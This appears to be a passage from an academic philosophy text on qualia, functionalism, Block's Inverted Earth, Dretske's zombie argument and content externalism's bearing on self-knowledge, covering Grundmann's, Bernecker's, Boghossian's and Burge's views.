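4. Nobody can know about a feature of a mental state that makes no difference to what the state causes.
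5. But people do know how their pains feel.
6. So no state without feeling could fill the whole role of pain.

A man in a state that functioned like a headache but lacked the feeling would groan, ask for aspirin and, after careful introspection, be convinced that he had a dreadful headache. Shoemaker asks what could count as evidence that he was wrong. A brain scan might show that he lacked some neural state that the rest of us have when we think we are in pain. But that would be relevant only if we already knew that our own states have feeling and that the neural difference matters, and we have no better evidence about ourselves than behaviour and introspection. Shoemaker adds that if causes determine reference as well as knowledge, we could not even talk about a feature that had no effects.

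Shoemaker says that this argument assumes only a causal theory of knowledge, on which a person can't know about something that makes no difference to her beliefs. It does not assume that untestable claims are meaningless. In *Introspection and Phenomenal Character*, he also calls phenomenal character self-intimating, meaning that by nature it makes its subject aware of it. *Hidden Qualia* objects that all our examples of qualia are introspectible because we could not have learned about any others, so the examples do not show that every quale is introspectible. But the argument against absent qualia needs only the pains we do know about. Self-intimation would not settle the matter anyway, because it ensures that someone with a feeling can become aware of it, but not that everyone who believes he has a feeling has one.

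Shoemaker can accept inverted qualia because he thinks that differences between qualities have effects. If Nora's spectrum inverted overnight, she would say so. An animal trained to press a red button would start pressing the green one if its spectrum inverted. On Shoemaker's account, two experiences are alike in quality if they tend to make the subject believe that the things she sees are alike. This defines similarity and difference among qualities without defining any particular quality. Nora and her twin have different qualities, but the relations of similarity and difference among Nora's qualities are the same as those among her twin's.

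### Block's reply

Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, accepts the causal theory of knowledge and agrees that we know how our pains feel, but he denies the third step. Even if there could be "ersatz pain", a state with the whole role of pain but no feeling, it would not follow that the feeling of real pain does nothing. The feeling might be crucial to producing the effects of real pain, while something else produces the same effects in ersatz pain.

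Block's example is a body that looks like yours from outside. Inside its head, a little man watches a bank of lights connected to the sense organs. The number of the current state is written on a blackboard. The man looks up that number and the pattern of lights in a huge table, presses the buttons the table specifies, and replaces the number with the one the table gives for the next state. The table describes you, so the body reacts to everything as you would. When you would call for aspirin because of a headache, the body calls for aspirin too. The man need not have a headache, and Block sees no obvious reason to suppose that the whole system has one.

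Block uses this example to explain what someone who believes in absent qualia has to accept, not to prove that absent qualia are possible. He admits that intuitions about such systems are easy to manipulate, and that the system seems to lack thoughts as much as feelings. A hydraulic computer works because of the fluid in it, although an electrical computer could do the same job without fluid. Nobody would infer that the fluid makes no difference to how the hydraulic one works.

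Block then distinguishes two things that Shoemaker might mean by saying that feeling makes no difference to what a state causes:

| | What it means for feeling to make no difference | Does this follow if absent qualia are possible? | Would it prevent us from knowing about feeling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reading | Nora's own pain could have lacked feeling and still had the same effects | No, any more than the hydraulic computer could have worked without its fluid | Yes, on a causal theory of knowledge |
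| Weak reading | Some other state without feeling could have the same effects | Yes, trivially | Only if we assume something much stronger about knowledge |

The argument needs the stronger assumption that we can know about a feature only if nothing without that feature could have had the same effects. A causal theory of knowledge does not include this assumption. Oscar knows that there is water in his glass because water caused his belief, although XYZ would have caused a belief in the same way. Shoemaker could say that we know our feelings better than we know what is in a glass, so introspection must meet the stricter standard. But that standard also causes trouble for his own position on inverted qualia. Nora's twin has a state with the same effects as Nora's experience of red but without its particular quality, so by that standard Nora could not know which quality her own experience has.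 Shoemaker would have to say that she knows only how her experiences resemble and differ from one another, which seems too little.

(There is a further question about what the man with ersatz pain believes. If beliefs about feelings get their content partly from the feelings, as Shoemaker allows for inverted twins, the man may not believe that he has a felt pain at all. His word "pain" might refer to ersatz pain, as the word "water" on Twin Earth refers to XYZ, and then he would be right to say that he is in it.)

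Shoemaker answered Block in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, and agreed with him that functionalism fails as a general theory of mind if absent qualia are possible. Block's reply to Shoemaker's 1975 argument seems to defeat it, but does not settle whether absent qualia are possible.

### Inverted Earth

The cases so far keep the surroundings the same and vary the thinker. Block (1990), in *Inverted Earth*, does the reverse, and argues that the result is a better objection than the inverted spectrum. On Inverted Earth everything has the opposite colour to its counterpart here, so that the sky is yellow and the grass is red. The colour words are switched too, and people there call their yellow sky "blue". Block's story then runs as follows:

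1. Scientists drug you, put colour-inverting lenses in your eyes and take you to Inverted Earth.
2. The lenses cancel the difference in colours. The yellow sky looks to you just as the blue sky did at home, and you notice nothing.
3. At first you are mistaken, because you believe that the sky is blue.
4. After many years among the locals, your colour words and colour thoughts come to concern the colours around you. When you say that the sky is "blue", you now mean that it is yellow, and you are right.
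5. Your experience of the sky has therefore come to represent yellow, but what it is like to have it has never changed.

The fourth step applies content externalism in the ordinary way. Block gives the example of a traveller who could recognise Margaret Thatcher before the journey. On arrival, the traveller would mistake Thatcher's twin for Thatcher, but after 50 years the traveller's thoughts on seeing the twin would be about the twin.

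Block's Inverted Earth case targets representationalism, also called intentionalism, the view that what an experience represents determines its phenomenal character. The course notes *Inverted earth* (2009) point out that the case bears most directly on the converse claim, that experiences with the same character must have the same content, but that it can also be used against intentionalism itself. Block also uses it against functionalists who define functional roles partly by things outside the body, for instance those who say that an experience has a certain quality because red things cause it and it guides action towards red things. The case does not count against functionalists who define roles only by what happens inside the body, because the lenses keep those roles the same throughout.

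The story has an advantage over an inversion within one person because nothing in your brain switches. You never have to relearn your words, so nobody needs to ask whether adapting has switched the qualities back. The asymmetries of human colour vision are still a problem, however, and Block again answers by imagining a species that lacks them.

On Block's account, Inverted Earth changes the content of colour concepts in roughly the way Twin Earth changes the content of the concept of water. The traveller's thought that the sky is "blue" changes its content, but her thought that the sky gives her an experience with *this* quality still refers to the same quality. To get a Twin Earth case about an experience, we would have to say that the quality changes as well.

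### When the quality depends on the surroundings

Fred Dretske, Michael Tye and William Lycan have all combined representationalism with the view that what an experience represents depends on its relations to the world. Levine explains in *Knowing What It's Like* that this combination is attractive to anyone who thinks the mind is physical. It is very hard to see how nerve impulses could amount to the reddish-orange character of seeing a sunset. On this view they don't have to, because reddish-orange is a property of the sky, and the experience gets its character by representing that property. Hallucinations are no problem for the view, since an experience can represent a sunset that isn't there.

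Such a theorist could answer Block by denying that the content of the experience ever changes. Dretske ties what an experience represents to the function that evolution gave the visual system, and a few decades on another planet do not change a person's evolutionary history. Tye has appealed to what normally causes a state under optimal conditions, and wearing inverting lenses hardly seems optimal. The traveller's experience would then still represent blue and keep its character. This reply is consistent, but it implies that the sky looks the wrong colour to her for the rest of her life, however well she adapts. It is also still a form of externalism, because it makes the quality depend on the distant past instead of the present surroundings.

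The other answer is to let the content change and the character with it. Bartlett, in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, notes that if colour content depends on a person's normal environment, a move to a place with a different-coloured sky must sooner or later change the colour qualities of her experiences. This fits the outlook of Lycan (2001), in *The Case for Phenomenal Externalism*. The three possibilities compare like this:

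| Case | Functional role inside the skin | Surroundings | Quality of the experience, and what "this quality" refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted spectrum | Same | Same | Different |
| Inverted Earth, if Block is right | Same | Different | Same |
| Inverted Earth, if the quality changes with the content | Same | Different | Different |

Only the last row is a Twin Earth case about a conscious quality in Putnam's sense. Someone who had lived on Inverted Earth from the start, with the lenses in place, could match Nora internally and yet have different thoughts about "this quality" because the sky there is a different colour, so the contents of those thoughts would be wide. But this result depends on the theory that character is a kind of wide content, so the case can't persuade anyone who doubts that theory.

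The drawback is that the traveller's experience of the sky changes to the opposite quality over decades without her ever noticing. A defender can say that the contents of her memories change too, so she misremembers how the sky used to look. Shoemaker thinks it incoherent that one person's spectrum could invert without any possibility of her detecting it. His reason is close to his argument against absent qualia, so Block's reply may weaken it. Even so, an unnoticed change from a blue sky to a yellow one is much harder to believe than an unnoticed change from water to XYZ. Speaks (2015), in *Is Phenomenal Character Out There in the World?*, credits Tye with making representationalism close to orthodoxy and reports that Tye rejects it in *Consciousness Revisited*.

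### Knowing what an experience is like

The simple version of the worry is that if the character of Nora's experience depends on the physical properties of tomatoes, she would have to study tomatoes to know what seeing them is like. Levine thinks externalists can answer this. They already say that Oscar can know he wants water without knowing any chemistry, because his thought about his desire uses the same concept as the desire and so has the same content. Similarly, Nora can represent her experience using the same representation that the experience uses, without needing a physicist's description of the colour.

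Dretske also explains how introspection could work without an inner glimpse of the experience. He compares it to displaced perception, in which someone learns about one thing by perceiving another, such as learning her weight by looking at a scale. On this model, Nora finds out what her experience is like by attending to how the tomato looks. De Sá Pereira, in *Knowing qualia*, thinks the model is worth keeping even if we give up Dretske's representationalism.

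Levine's own objection concerns a different ability, the ability to tell whether two experiences are the same or different. When Oedipus plans to marry Jocasta, he doesn't know that she is his mother and can't discover it by reflection. But he can know by reflection that his thought of Jocasta and his thought of his mother are different thoughts. Learning who she is would not show him that they had been the same thought all along. Content externalists can accept this, because a thought has a vehicle as well as a content. The vehicle is the inner item that carries the content, much as a written word carries its meaning. Two thoughts can have the same external content but different vehicles.

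If the character of an experience is nothing but its external content, this explanation is not available. Levine imagines a fish-like creature with an eye on each side of its head. It moves back and forth along a track and can't turn round, so each eye sees only one half of its world. Red things seen through one eye give it the experience that green things give it through the other. When it sees red things on both sides, it judges that its two experiences differ and that the things differ in colour. Visitors could later convince it that the colours are the same. It would be absurd for the creature to conclude that the experiences had also been alike. But the view that character is content implies that they were, because on a causal theory of content both experiences represent the same colour.

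An externalist could reply that such a creature is impossible. People can have two concepts of Venus without realising that both refer to the same planet, because they see it in the morning and again in the evening. But the link between a colour and the system that detects it may be too direct to allow a similar mistake. Levine answers that if experience represents the world as language does, it should always be possible to represent one thing in two ways without realising it. He asks his opponents to explain what would prevent this.

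Shoemaker has since suggested that experiences represent "appearance properties" as well as colours. On one version, a tomato's appearance property is its disposition to cause experiences with a certain quality. The creature's two experiences would then differ in content after all. But this explains a difference in content by a difference in quality, so it can't be used to reduce quality to content. An externalist could instead let the character of an experience depend on its vehicle as well as its content. Levine agrees that this would remove the conflict with self-knowledge, but it would also bring back the problem of how something in the brain can affect what an experience is like. His argument therefore seems strong against the claim that character is nothing more than external content, but it doesn't rule out a weaker externalism on which the surroundings contribute to character.

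Another worry about self-knowledge arises even if the qualities themselves don't depend on the environment. To know what her experience is like, a person has to apply some concept to it, and that concept may have wide content. Suppose Nora has learned from her friends to call the taste of certain wines "mineral", and she relies on them for what the word means. In a community that used the word slightly differently, she could take the same sip and say the same word, but she would be making a different judgement about how the wine tastes to her. If externalism about "water" threatens Oscar's knowledge of his own thoughts, externalism about "mineral" threatens Nora's knowledge of her own experience in the same way.

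The two Marys borrowed their concepts of experience in much the same way. Alter's *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument* replies to Ball's *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts* (2009) that even if such borrowing is possible, the main arguments about Mary would need only modest changes. While Nora is tasting the wine, she can think of its taste as "this", as Mary could once she had seen a tomato. But if Nora wants to know whether it is the taste her friends call "mineral", or the one she tasted last year, she needs a concept that lasts longer than the sip.

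## The test applied to belief, and to having thoughts at all

Nora needs concepts to classify her thoughts as well as her tastes. Suppose she thinks that it will rain tomorrow. She may know at least three things about this thought:

1. What she thinks, which is that it will rain tomorrow and not, say, that the shops will be shut.
2. That she believes it, and doesn't merely suppose, hope or doubt it.
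3. That she has thoughts at all.

Grundmann, in *How I know I am not a Zombie*, says that most of us are convinced that we know directly, without observing our own behaviour, what we are thinking, whether we believe it or take some other attitude to it, and that we have thoughts at all. The debate about externalism has mostly concerned knowledge of content, and Bernecker (2009), in *Self-Knowledge and the Bounds of Authenticity*, complains that philosophers pay little or no attention to knowledge of the attitude. A Twin Earth argument might vary the attitude, or remove thought altogether, without changing the thinker's inner workings. Externalists would then have to explain more than how people know the contents of their thoughts.

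### Believing, doubting and supposing

Externalists usually explain knowledge of content as Burge does. When Nora judges that she is thinking that it will rain, her judgement includes that thought, so the two can't differ in content. Bernecker calls this the inclusion theory. He argued in 1996 that it explains how Nora knows *what* she believes, but not how she knows that she believes it rather than, say, doubts it.

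The judgement includes the content but not the attitude. If Nora actually doubts that it will rain and judges "I believe that it will rain", she gets the content right and the attitude wrong. (There is an exception for "thinking" in the thin sense of having something in mind, because nobody can judge that she is thinking about rain without having rain in mind. But judging that you believe something doesn't make you believe it.)

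Bernecker (2025) restates the argument in *Remembering Memory* and calls his position a weak form of compatibilism. He thinks that if externalism is true, Nora can know with special authority that she believes it will rain only on the assumption that she has thoughts and that her attitude is belief. Without that assumption, she is in no better position to know her own attitudes than to know other people's.

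This conclusion is much stronger than the argument about inclusion supports, because something else might explain how people know their attitudes. Gareth Evans proposed that we find out whether we believe something by considering whether it is true. Nora looks at the clouds and the forecast, concludes that it will rain, and can then say that she believes it. She seems to learn her attitude as well as its content, since concluding that it will rain normally involves believing it. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, objects that considering the question may create a new belief instead of revealing one that Nora already had. She also argues that the method doesn't give people knowledge of beliefs they hold but aren't thinking about. These are real limits, but the inclusion theory also applies only to thoughts a person is having now, so the objections don't show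 that attitudes are harder to know than contents.

Bernecker thinks we can't tell by reflection that a state is a belief, and his comparison with memory helps to explain why. A real memory can feel unfamiliar, though philosophers have suggested that we recognise memories by a feeling of familiarity. Even if memories usually felt more familiar than fantasies, we could not learn this by reflection alone.

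He also discusses a proposal by James Urmson that could make the problem easier. Urmson held that remembering and imagining have different standards of success. If Nora imagines a monster with three legs and eleven eyes, we can complain that the eyes don't look much like eyes, but not that she has never seen such a thing. If she is trying to remember something, it matters whether she gets the facts right. Urmson thought that people know immediately, without evidence, which of the two they are doing. Perhaps Nora can tell in the same way whether she believes it will rain or is only supposing it, since only if she believes it would she count herself mistaken if it stayed dry. Bernecker agrees that memory aims at truth, but takes this to mean that the mechanism behind it has the function of tracking the truth, whatever the person intends. If belief works like that too, Nora's intentions don't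 settle what her attitude is, and she may not know it immediately.

Bernecker's 2009 paper is more lenient about accuracy. On its account, someone can know her attitude if the one she ascribes to herself is close enough to the one she has, for instance if both have the same direction of fit. (A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit a desire.) Someone who mistakes a strong suspicion for a belief might still know her own mind fairly well.

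### Another community's word "belief"

The discussion so far has not involved a change in the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Bernecker and a 2001 article by John Gibbons for the claim that externalism may rule out knowing one's attitudes from the armchair. The reason it gives is that what counts as "belief" might vary between linguistic communities.

We can construct such a case. Nora is repairing a boiler on the working assumption that a valve is faulty, though she hasn't made up her mind. Her community doesn't count working assumptions as beliefs. Her twin's situation is the same except that the twin's community does count them. Both are unsure where the word "belief" stops applying and rely on other people to settle it. When each says "I believe that the valve is faulty", Nora is wrong and her twin is right. Neither could discover this by reflection, because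 it depends on how other people talk.

This case shows how someone could misclassify her own attitude, but Nora and her twin take the same attitude to the same content, and their states play the same role in what they do next. They differ only in the concept they use to classify those states. The case therefore resembles those of "arthritis" and "mineral", and because "belief" is used deferentially, it doesn't show that the word is Twin-Earthable. It gives no more reason to doubt Nora's knowledge of her beliefs than to doubt a patient's knowledge of his arthritis. She can also know, without settling what "belief" means, that she is treating the valve as faulty and hasn't made up her mind.

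To vary the attitude itself, we need a state that plays the same role inside both twins but is a belief in one and something else in the other. Similar cases are easy to find for attitudes that require truth. Nora locked her door and her twin didn't lock his, so although they have exactly similar impressions of having done so, only Nora remembers it. This would not surprise an internalist, because remembering, unlike believing, obviously requires something outside the person's present state of mind, as does being jealous of a rival.

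A historical theory of belief might provide a better case. Suppose that a state counts as a belief only if it comes from a mechanism whose function is to track the truth, and that mechanisms get their functions from evolution. In Nora's twin, a mechanism that evolved to produce comforting thoughts happens to work just like Nora's belief-forming mechanism. He relies on what it produces, reasons from it and drops it when the evidence goes against it, but on this theory he is not forming beliefs.

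The argument against swapping pain seems to work here as well. If someone treats a thought in all these ways, it is hard to see what more believing it would require. A historical theory is more plausible for content, because a state's content concerns things beyond the thinker. Whether someone believes that content seems to depend mainly on what he does with it.

### What Dretske thinks introspection leaves out

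In *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?*, Dretske turns to the third kind of knowledge. His zombies look and act like people but aren't aware of anything, whereas the man with ersatz pain lacked only a feeling. Dretske doesn't doubt that his readers know they are not zombies, but he can't see how they know it.

When Nora looks into the fridge and sees a bottle of beer, she is aware of the bottle, its shape and its colour. All of these would be the same if she were a zombie, so nothing she sees indicates that she sees it. Similarly, she can feel the difference between glass and sandpaper, but not the difference between feeling glass and not feeling it.

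Dretske doubts that pain is a better clue, even though zombies don't have any. He compares it to a "crock", his word for a rock that you see. There can be no crocks in a world where you are a zombie, but you can't use a crock to prove that you are not one, because it looks exactly like a rock, and you would first have to know that you were seeing it. Similarly, if we take away a person's awareness of her pain, what remains, which he calls protopain, might be a bodily injury that a zombie could have too. Many philosophers would deny that anything with the felt quality of pain remains once the awareness has gone. Dretske also considers the alternative that pain is itself an awareness of the injury. On that view, Nora could use her pain as a clue only if she were aware of that awareness, and he thinks that people are aware of bottles but not of their experiences of bottles.

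Dretske, in *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing That You Think It*, makes a similar claim about thoughts. In his example, Clyde's friend Harold phones to say that he is going on holiday. Several practical jokers can imitate Harold perfectly, so Clyde can't tell by listening that the caller is Harold. He has the call traced and finds that it is. Clyde knows what Harold said from hearing it, but knows that Harold said it from the trace. Dretske suggests that Nora likewise knows *what* she thinks by introspection, but has to learn *that* she thinks it in some other way, perhaps from her parents or teachers.

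This suits Dretske's theory of content. A thermometer represents the temperature because people gave it the function of indicating temperature. If we know it is a thermometer, its pointer shows us what temperature it represents. But unless someone has added a label, nothing in the pointer or the casing shows that it represents anything, and it could be a paperweight. Dretske thinks that brain states get their functions from evolution and learning, and that these don't leave a label either.

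Roche and Roche, in *Dretske on self-knowledge and contrastive focus*, explain that we can say without contradiction that Nora can know by introspection what she thinks but not that she thinks it, because the two claims involve different contrasts. If a man lends a friend $300 because he thinks that is how much the friend needs, his reason explains why he lent $300 and not $500, but not why he was the one to lend it. Similarly, Nora might be able to rule out that she thinks something other than that it will rain, but not that she merely hopes it will rain.

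Roche and Roche, in *Authority without privilege*, then argue that Dretske cannot keep the optimistic half of his view. Dretske says that when Nora thinks that it will rain, she is aware of a proposition, and that a proposition indicates nothing because it may be false, so her awareness of it doesn't reveal that she thinks it. But suppose Omar knows that Nora is thinking something, and he himself happens to be thinking that it will rain. He is aware of the same proposition, but that doesn't let him tell what she is thinking. If Nora has nothing more to go on, she can't tell either.

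This objection seems right. Dretske might answer that Nora's relation to her own thinking differs from Omar's, but he denies that she is aware of her thinking. Roche and Roche suggest that he should claim only that Nora is an authority on her thoughts in the way a fuel gauge is an authority on the tank. The best way to find out whether she thinks it will rain is to ask her whether it will rain. But a gauge doesn't know anything, so this authority is much less than people usually think they have.

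### A duplicate from the swamp

Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical duplicate of a living person. The duplicate, known as Swampman, walks and talks like the original. His inner states have the same functional roles, but he has no history of evolution or learning.

Dretske's theory also implies that Swampman has no thoughts. Grundmann illustrates the theory with a frog. In the frog's ancestors, a certain type of neural state carried information about passing flies. Frogs in which this state triggered a snap at the fly got more food, so in later frogs the state came to trigger the snap reliably. In this way it acquired the function of indicating flies, and it now represents a fly even when something else sets it off. Swampman's states have never acquired any functions, so according to Dretske they represent nothing.

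Swampman matches the original more closely than Oscar's twin matches Oscar, since even the molecules are the same. But Swampman has no thought that corresponds to "I am thinking", so he is not even mistaken when he makes the sounds. The case therefore doesn't give us two thoughts with different contents, or show that "thinking" could refer to something else when a twin says it. It raises the question of how Nora knows that she is not like Swampman. Bernecker (2000), in *Knowing the world by knowing one's mind*, agrees with Dretske that introspection doesn't enable her to rule out that she is like him.

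A quick answer is that only someone with thoughts can believe that she has thoughts, so Nora's belief can't be false. Grundmann and others put this answer to Dretske at a conference, and he made two replies. The first is that the answer works only for belief. A zombie might have beliefs but no feelings, and could then falsely believe that it had feelings.

Dretske's second reply is that a belief may not be knowledge even if it is impossible to hold it falsely. Suppose that nobody can live without a certain trace element, and that Nora, who knows no biology, guesses that her body contains it. She can't be wrong, because without the element she would be dead and have no beliefs, but she is still only guessing. Dretske concludes that knowledge requires grounds that carry information about the fact in question. This seems correct about Nora's guess, and Grundmann still has to find such grounds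 for the belief that one has thoughts.

### Grundmann's reply

Grundmann separates two arguments for the view that nobody can know by introspection that she has thoughts. The first starts from the premise that knowledge requires reasons whose content supports the belief. The content of Nora's thought is that it will rain, which doesn't support the belief that she has a thought. If externalism is true, the inner features of her state don't settle whether it has content either. Grundmann accepts everything here except the starting premise, which Dretske has no right to use. On Dretske's own account, knowledge requires only a belief that is causally based on information, and a state can carry information about a fact without representing it. (Smoke carries information about fire.)

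The second argument is that Nora contains no information about whether her states represent anything. The same neural state could have occurred without the history that gives it content, so its occurrence doesn't indicate that it has any. Grundmann agrees about its occurrence, but he thinks that its functional role does carry the information:

1. On Dretske's theory, Nora's state has content because earlier states of the same type carried information about something.
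2. That history also caused states of this type to acquire the functional role they now have.
3. If Nora's state had no content, the history would have been missing.
4. No other cause was available to produce the role, so the state would not have had its role.
5. So the fact that the state has its role carries the information that it represents something.

The frog's neurons might have fired without the history, but they would not have triggered a snap at the fly. The past events that gave the state its content have left an effect inside the frog. The reply is elegant because it uses Dretske's own theory of content to find the information he thought was missing.

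### Two definitions of information

Whether the last step is correct depends on what it means to carry information. Dretske defined this in two ways. In his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal carries the information that P only if the probability of P, given the signal, is exactly 1. In his earlier paper "Conclusive Reasons", a signal carries the information that P if the signal would not have occurred had P been false. To apply the second definition, we consider the nearest alternative, which is the situation most like the actual one among those where P is false.

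Some invented numbers show how the definitions differ. Suppose that a million creatures have states with the functional roles of human thoughts, and that exactly one of them came out of a swamp. The probability that a creature's states have content, given their roles, is then 0.999999. Suppose also that a million people have the experience of seeing a table, and that a real table causes each experience.

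| Signal | Possible information | Probability given the signal | Does the signal carry it on the first definition? | Does the signal carry it on the second definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state has the functional role of a thought | The state has content | 0.999999 | No | Yes, if Grundmann is right about the nearest alternative |
| Someone has an experience of a table | There is a table there | 1 | Yes | Yes, because without the table she would not have had the experience |
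| Someone has an experience of a table | She is not a brain in a vat in a world without tables | 1 | Yes | No, because a scientist could give such a brain the same experience |

The last two rows show why Dretske needs the second definition. On the first definition, a signal that carries some information also carries whatever follows from it, because a logical consequence of something with a probability of 1 also has a probability of 1. Grundmann credits Christoph Jäger with pointing this out. So a signal that carried the information that there is a table there would also carry the information that the person is not a brain in a world without tables. Likewise, if Nora's state carried the information that she thinks that it will rain, it would also carry the information that she thinks. Dretske accepts that her state carries the information that she thinks that it will rain but denies that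 it carries the information that she thinks, which is possible only on the second definition.

Dretske could not solve the problem by using the first definition throughout. Nora's swamp duplicate would have the same neural state without thinking that it will rain, so any chance of such a duplicate lowers the probability of that content below 1 as well. He would then lose the knowledge of content that he wants to keep.

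Grundmann applies the second definition to attitudes too. If the mind has one module for beliefs and another for perceptions, a content's presence in the belief module carries the information that it is a belief, because a perception would have been in the other module. This is a reasonable answer to Bernecker, provided that the mind has such modules and that being in the belief module makes a state a belief.

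### Is Swampman too remote to matter?

Dretske could object to step 4 that Swampman, a person assembled by lightning, has the role without the history. Grundmann replies that the second definition concerns only the nearest alternative in which a state lacks content, and Swampman's world is very far away. If worlds that distant counted, so would worlds where an evil demon causes all our experiences, and then nobody's eyes would carry information about the material world. Dretske rejects that conclusion, so he can't use Swampman against Grundmann.

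Grundmann seems right about Swampman, but there may be nearer alternatives. One is the first frog in which a mutation happened to connect the right neurons to the tongue. Its neural state already had the role, but natural selection had not yet given it a function, so on a strictly historical theory it had no content. Mutations are far more ordinary than Swampman's origin, so the example suggests that the role of a single simple state is weaker evidence of content than Grundmann supposes. But a whole human mind that arose by mutation, without earlier selection or learning, would require an enormous number of coincidences, which makes it almost as remote as Swampman. Grundmann's reply therefore still works for the most important question, the zombie question of whether a person has thoughts at all.

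Grundmann may be more cautious than necessary in allowing that Nora's neural state could have occurred without the history, lacking only its role. Human brains owe much of their structure to evolution and learning, so the state might not have occurred without that history. Its occurrence would then carry the information as well.

### Does this count as introspection?

For Nora to know that she has thoughts, Dretske's account also requires her belief that she has them to be causally based on the information carried. Grundmann doesn't explain in detail how a functional role could cause this belief. Part of a thought's role may be to produce the belief that one is thinking. If so, the role includes the belief and can't cause it. He would do better to appeal to the rest of the role, such as how the thought guides inference and action, and to say that the mechanism that produces Nora's belief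 responds only to states connected in this way. This is plausible, but whether people have such a mechanism is an empirical question.

Even if they do, it may seem odd that introspection could give Nora knowledge that depends on what happened to her ancestors. Grundmann answers that we don't distinguish sources of knowledge by what they tell us about. Nora can learn that she is nervous about a test by introspection or by watching her own behaviour. He holds that introspective knowledge doesn't depend on sense perception or on reasons whose content supports it. The information comes from an unconscious fact, which Nora need not be able to notice.

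This account counts too much as introspection. If the predictions of Byrne's clairvoyant were reliable, he would know the winners of horse races without using his senses or having reasons, but nobody would say that he introspects them. Grundmann needs to add that introspection is a way of knowing about one's own mind. This does not weaken his argument, because the belief that one has thoughts is about one's own mind. Only Nora can form the belief that she has thoughts directly from the roles of her states, so the method is also peculiar to her.

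Grundmann therefore describes introspection in a fairly ordinary sense, but it isn't what Dretske was looking for. Dretske asked what a person is aware of that indicates that she is aware, and Grundmann answers that she can know that she is aware without being aware of any such thing. Readers who think knowledge requires reasons they could find by reflection will not accept this. Grundmann himself says that on their view of knowledge, externalism about content has far-reaching sceptical consequences.

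He also tries Robert Nozick's definition of knowledge, which doesn't require grounds. On this definition, Nora knows something if her belief is true, she would not hold it if it were false, and she would still hold it if conditions were slightly different. If she had no thoughts, she would not believe that she had any. A guess about a trace element doesn't meet the last condition, since she might easily have guessed differently. A stubborn conviction about it would meet that condition, so Dretske's objection still has some force.

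Ramm (2024), in *How to Know That You're Not a Zombie*, looks for an answer in Advaita Vedanta, a school of Indian philosophy. Ramm accepts that people who try to introspect their awareness find only the objects they are aware of, but proposes that awareness is self-luminous, which would explain why they also seem to know directly that they are aware. This is closer to what Dretske asked for. But if Dretske's theory of content is correct, knowing that she is aware would help Nora know that she has thoughts only if awareness also requires the right history.

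## Whether a change of environment deprives someone of knowledge of their thoughts

A person's attitudes are hard to change from outside, but externalists think a different liquid in the environment is enough to change the content of a first-order thought. Comparing Oscar with his twin doesn't show how this affects self-knowledge, because each man has only ever had one of the two thoughts and never needs to tell them apart. Philosophers therefore imagine one man who lives on both planets.

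### Oscar moves to Twin Earth

Suppose someone takes Oscar to Twin Earth while he is asleep, and he notices nothing. At first his word "water" still refers to H2O. Over the following years he drinks XYZ, washes in it and discusses it with people whose word "water" refers to it. Most externalists agree that he eventually acquires his neighbours' concept, so that when he thinks "water is wet" he is thinking that twater is wet. Philosophers call this slow switching.

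In Burge's 1988 version, which Kraay (2002) quotes in *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*, the traveller goes back and forth between the two planets for decades. Someone then tells him about the switches and asks when they happened. He can't work this out by comparing his thoughts, because the thoughts he had on one planet seemed just like those he had on the other.

It is not obvious when a switch is complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, Jane Heal observes that a traveller who had just arrived would explain "water" with examples from both planets, such as last week's bath on Earth and the glass now in front of him. She suggests that the switch is complete when samples from the new planet have become his standard for deciding what else to call "water".

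Externalists also disagree about what happens to the old concept. On the replacement view, Oscar loses the concept of water when he acquires the concept of twater. On the addition view, he keeps the old concept and uses the same word for both.

### From "cannot tell" to "does not know"

Oscar has now lived on Twin Earth for years, and he is thinking a thought that he would express as "water is wet". Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, argues that if externalism is true, Oscar doesn't know what he is thinking. The argument has these steps:

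1. Oscar is thinking that twater is wet.
2. Unless he investigates his surroundings, he can't tell this thought from the thought that water is wet.
3. Because of the switch, it is a relevant possibility that he is thinking that water is wet instead.
4. To know something, a person must be able to rule out the relevant possibilities in which it is false.
5. So, unless he investigates his surroundings, Oscar doesn't know that he is thinking that twater is wet.

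The argument is limited to relevant alternatives to avoid denying people too much knowledge. A shopper can know by looking that she has a dime in her hand, although she could not tell it from every imaginable forgery. Many philosophers say that she has to rule out only the relevant alternatives, and that an alternative isn't relevant just because it is logically possible. Boghossian accepts this, so he doesn't use the argument against someone who has never left Earth. But if counterfeit money is common in the area, the shopper must be able to rule out a forgery to know that she has a dime, even if she has never heard of the forgeries. Boghossian thinks that Oscar's travels make the twin thought relevant in the same way, even though Oscar knows nothing about them.

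Boghossian presents the argument as a paradox and doesn't believe that people are ignorant of their own minds. He also argues, without relying on externalism, that nobody could know the content of a thought just by looking inwards.

### Why the self-ascription stays true

Burge holds that someone can know which thought he is thinking even if he cannot tell the thoughts apart. His main example is the judgement "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration", quoted in the course notes *Burge on ‘basic self-knowledge’* (2004). Anyone who makes this judgement is thereby thinking that writing requires concentration, so making the judgement is enough to make it true. Burge calls such judgements self-verifying.

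Like Nora's judgement about rain, Oscar's judgement "I am thinking that water is wet" contains the thought that it is about. Whatever gives the contained thought its content therefore also settles which thought Oscar ascribes to himself. If years on Twin Earth change the first, they change the second too. There are four combinations to consider:

| What Oscar is thinking | What he judges that he is thinking | Would the judgement be true? | Can this happen? |
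|---|---|---|---|
| That water is wet | That water is wet | Yes | Yes, on Earth |
| That twater is wet | That twater is wet | Yes | Yes, after the switch |
| Only that water is wet | That twater is wet | No | No, because in making the judgement he would also think that twater is wet |
| Only that twater is wet | That water is wet | No | No, because in making the judgement he would also think that water is wet |

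The word "only" is necessary because a person can have two thoughts at once. If Oscar was thinking that water is wet while judging that he was thinking that twater is wet, he would be thinking both things, and his judgement would still be true.

The shopper has no such protection. If she takes a perfect forgery for a dime, she makes what Burge calls a brute error, one that doesn't result from carelessness, malfunction or irrationality. *Burge on our privileged access to the external world* attributes to him the view that introspective judgements are immune to brute errors. The last two rows show why this holds for judgements that contain the thoughts they are about.

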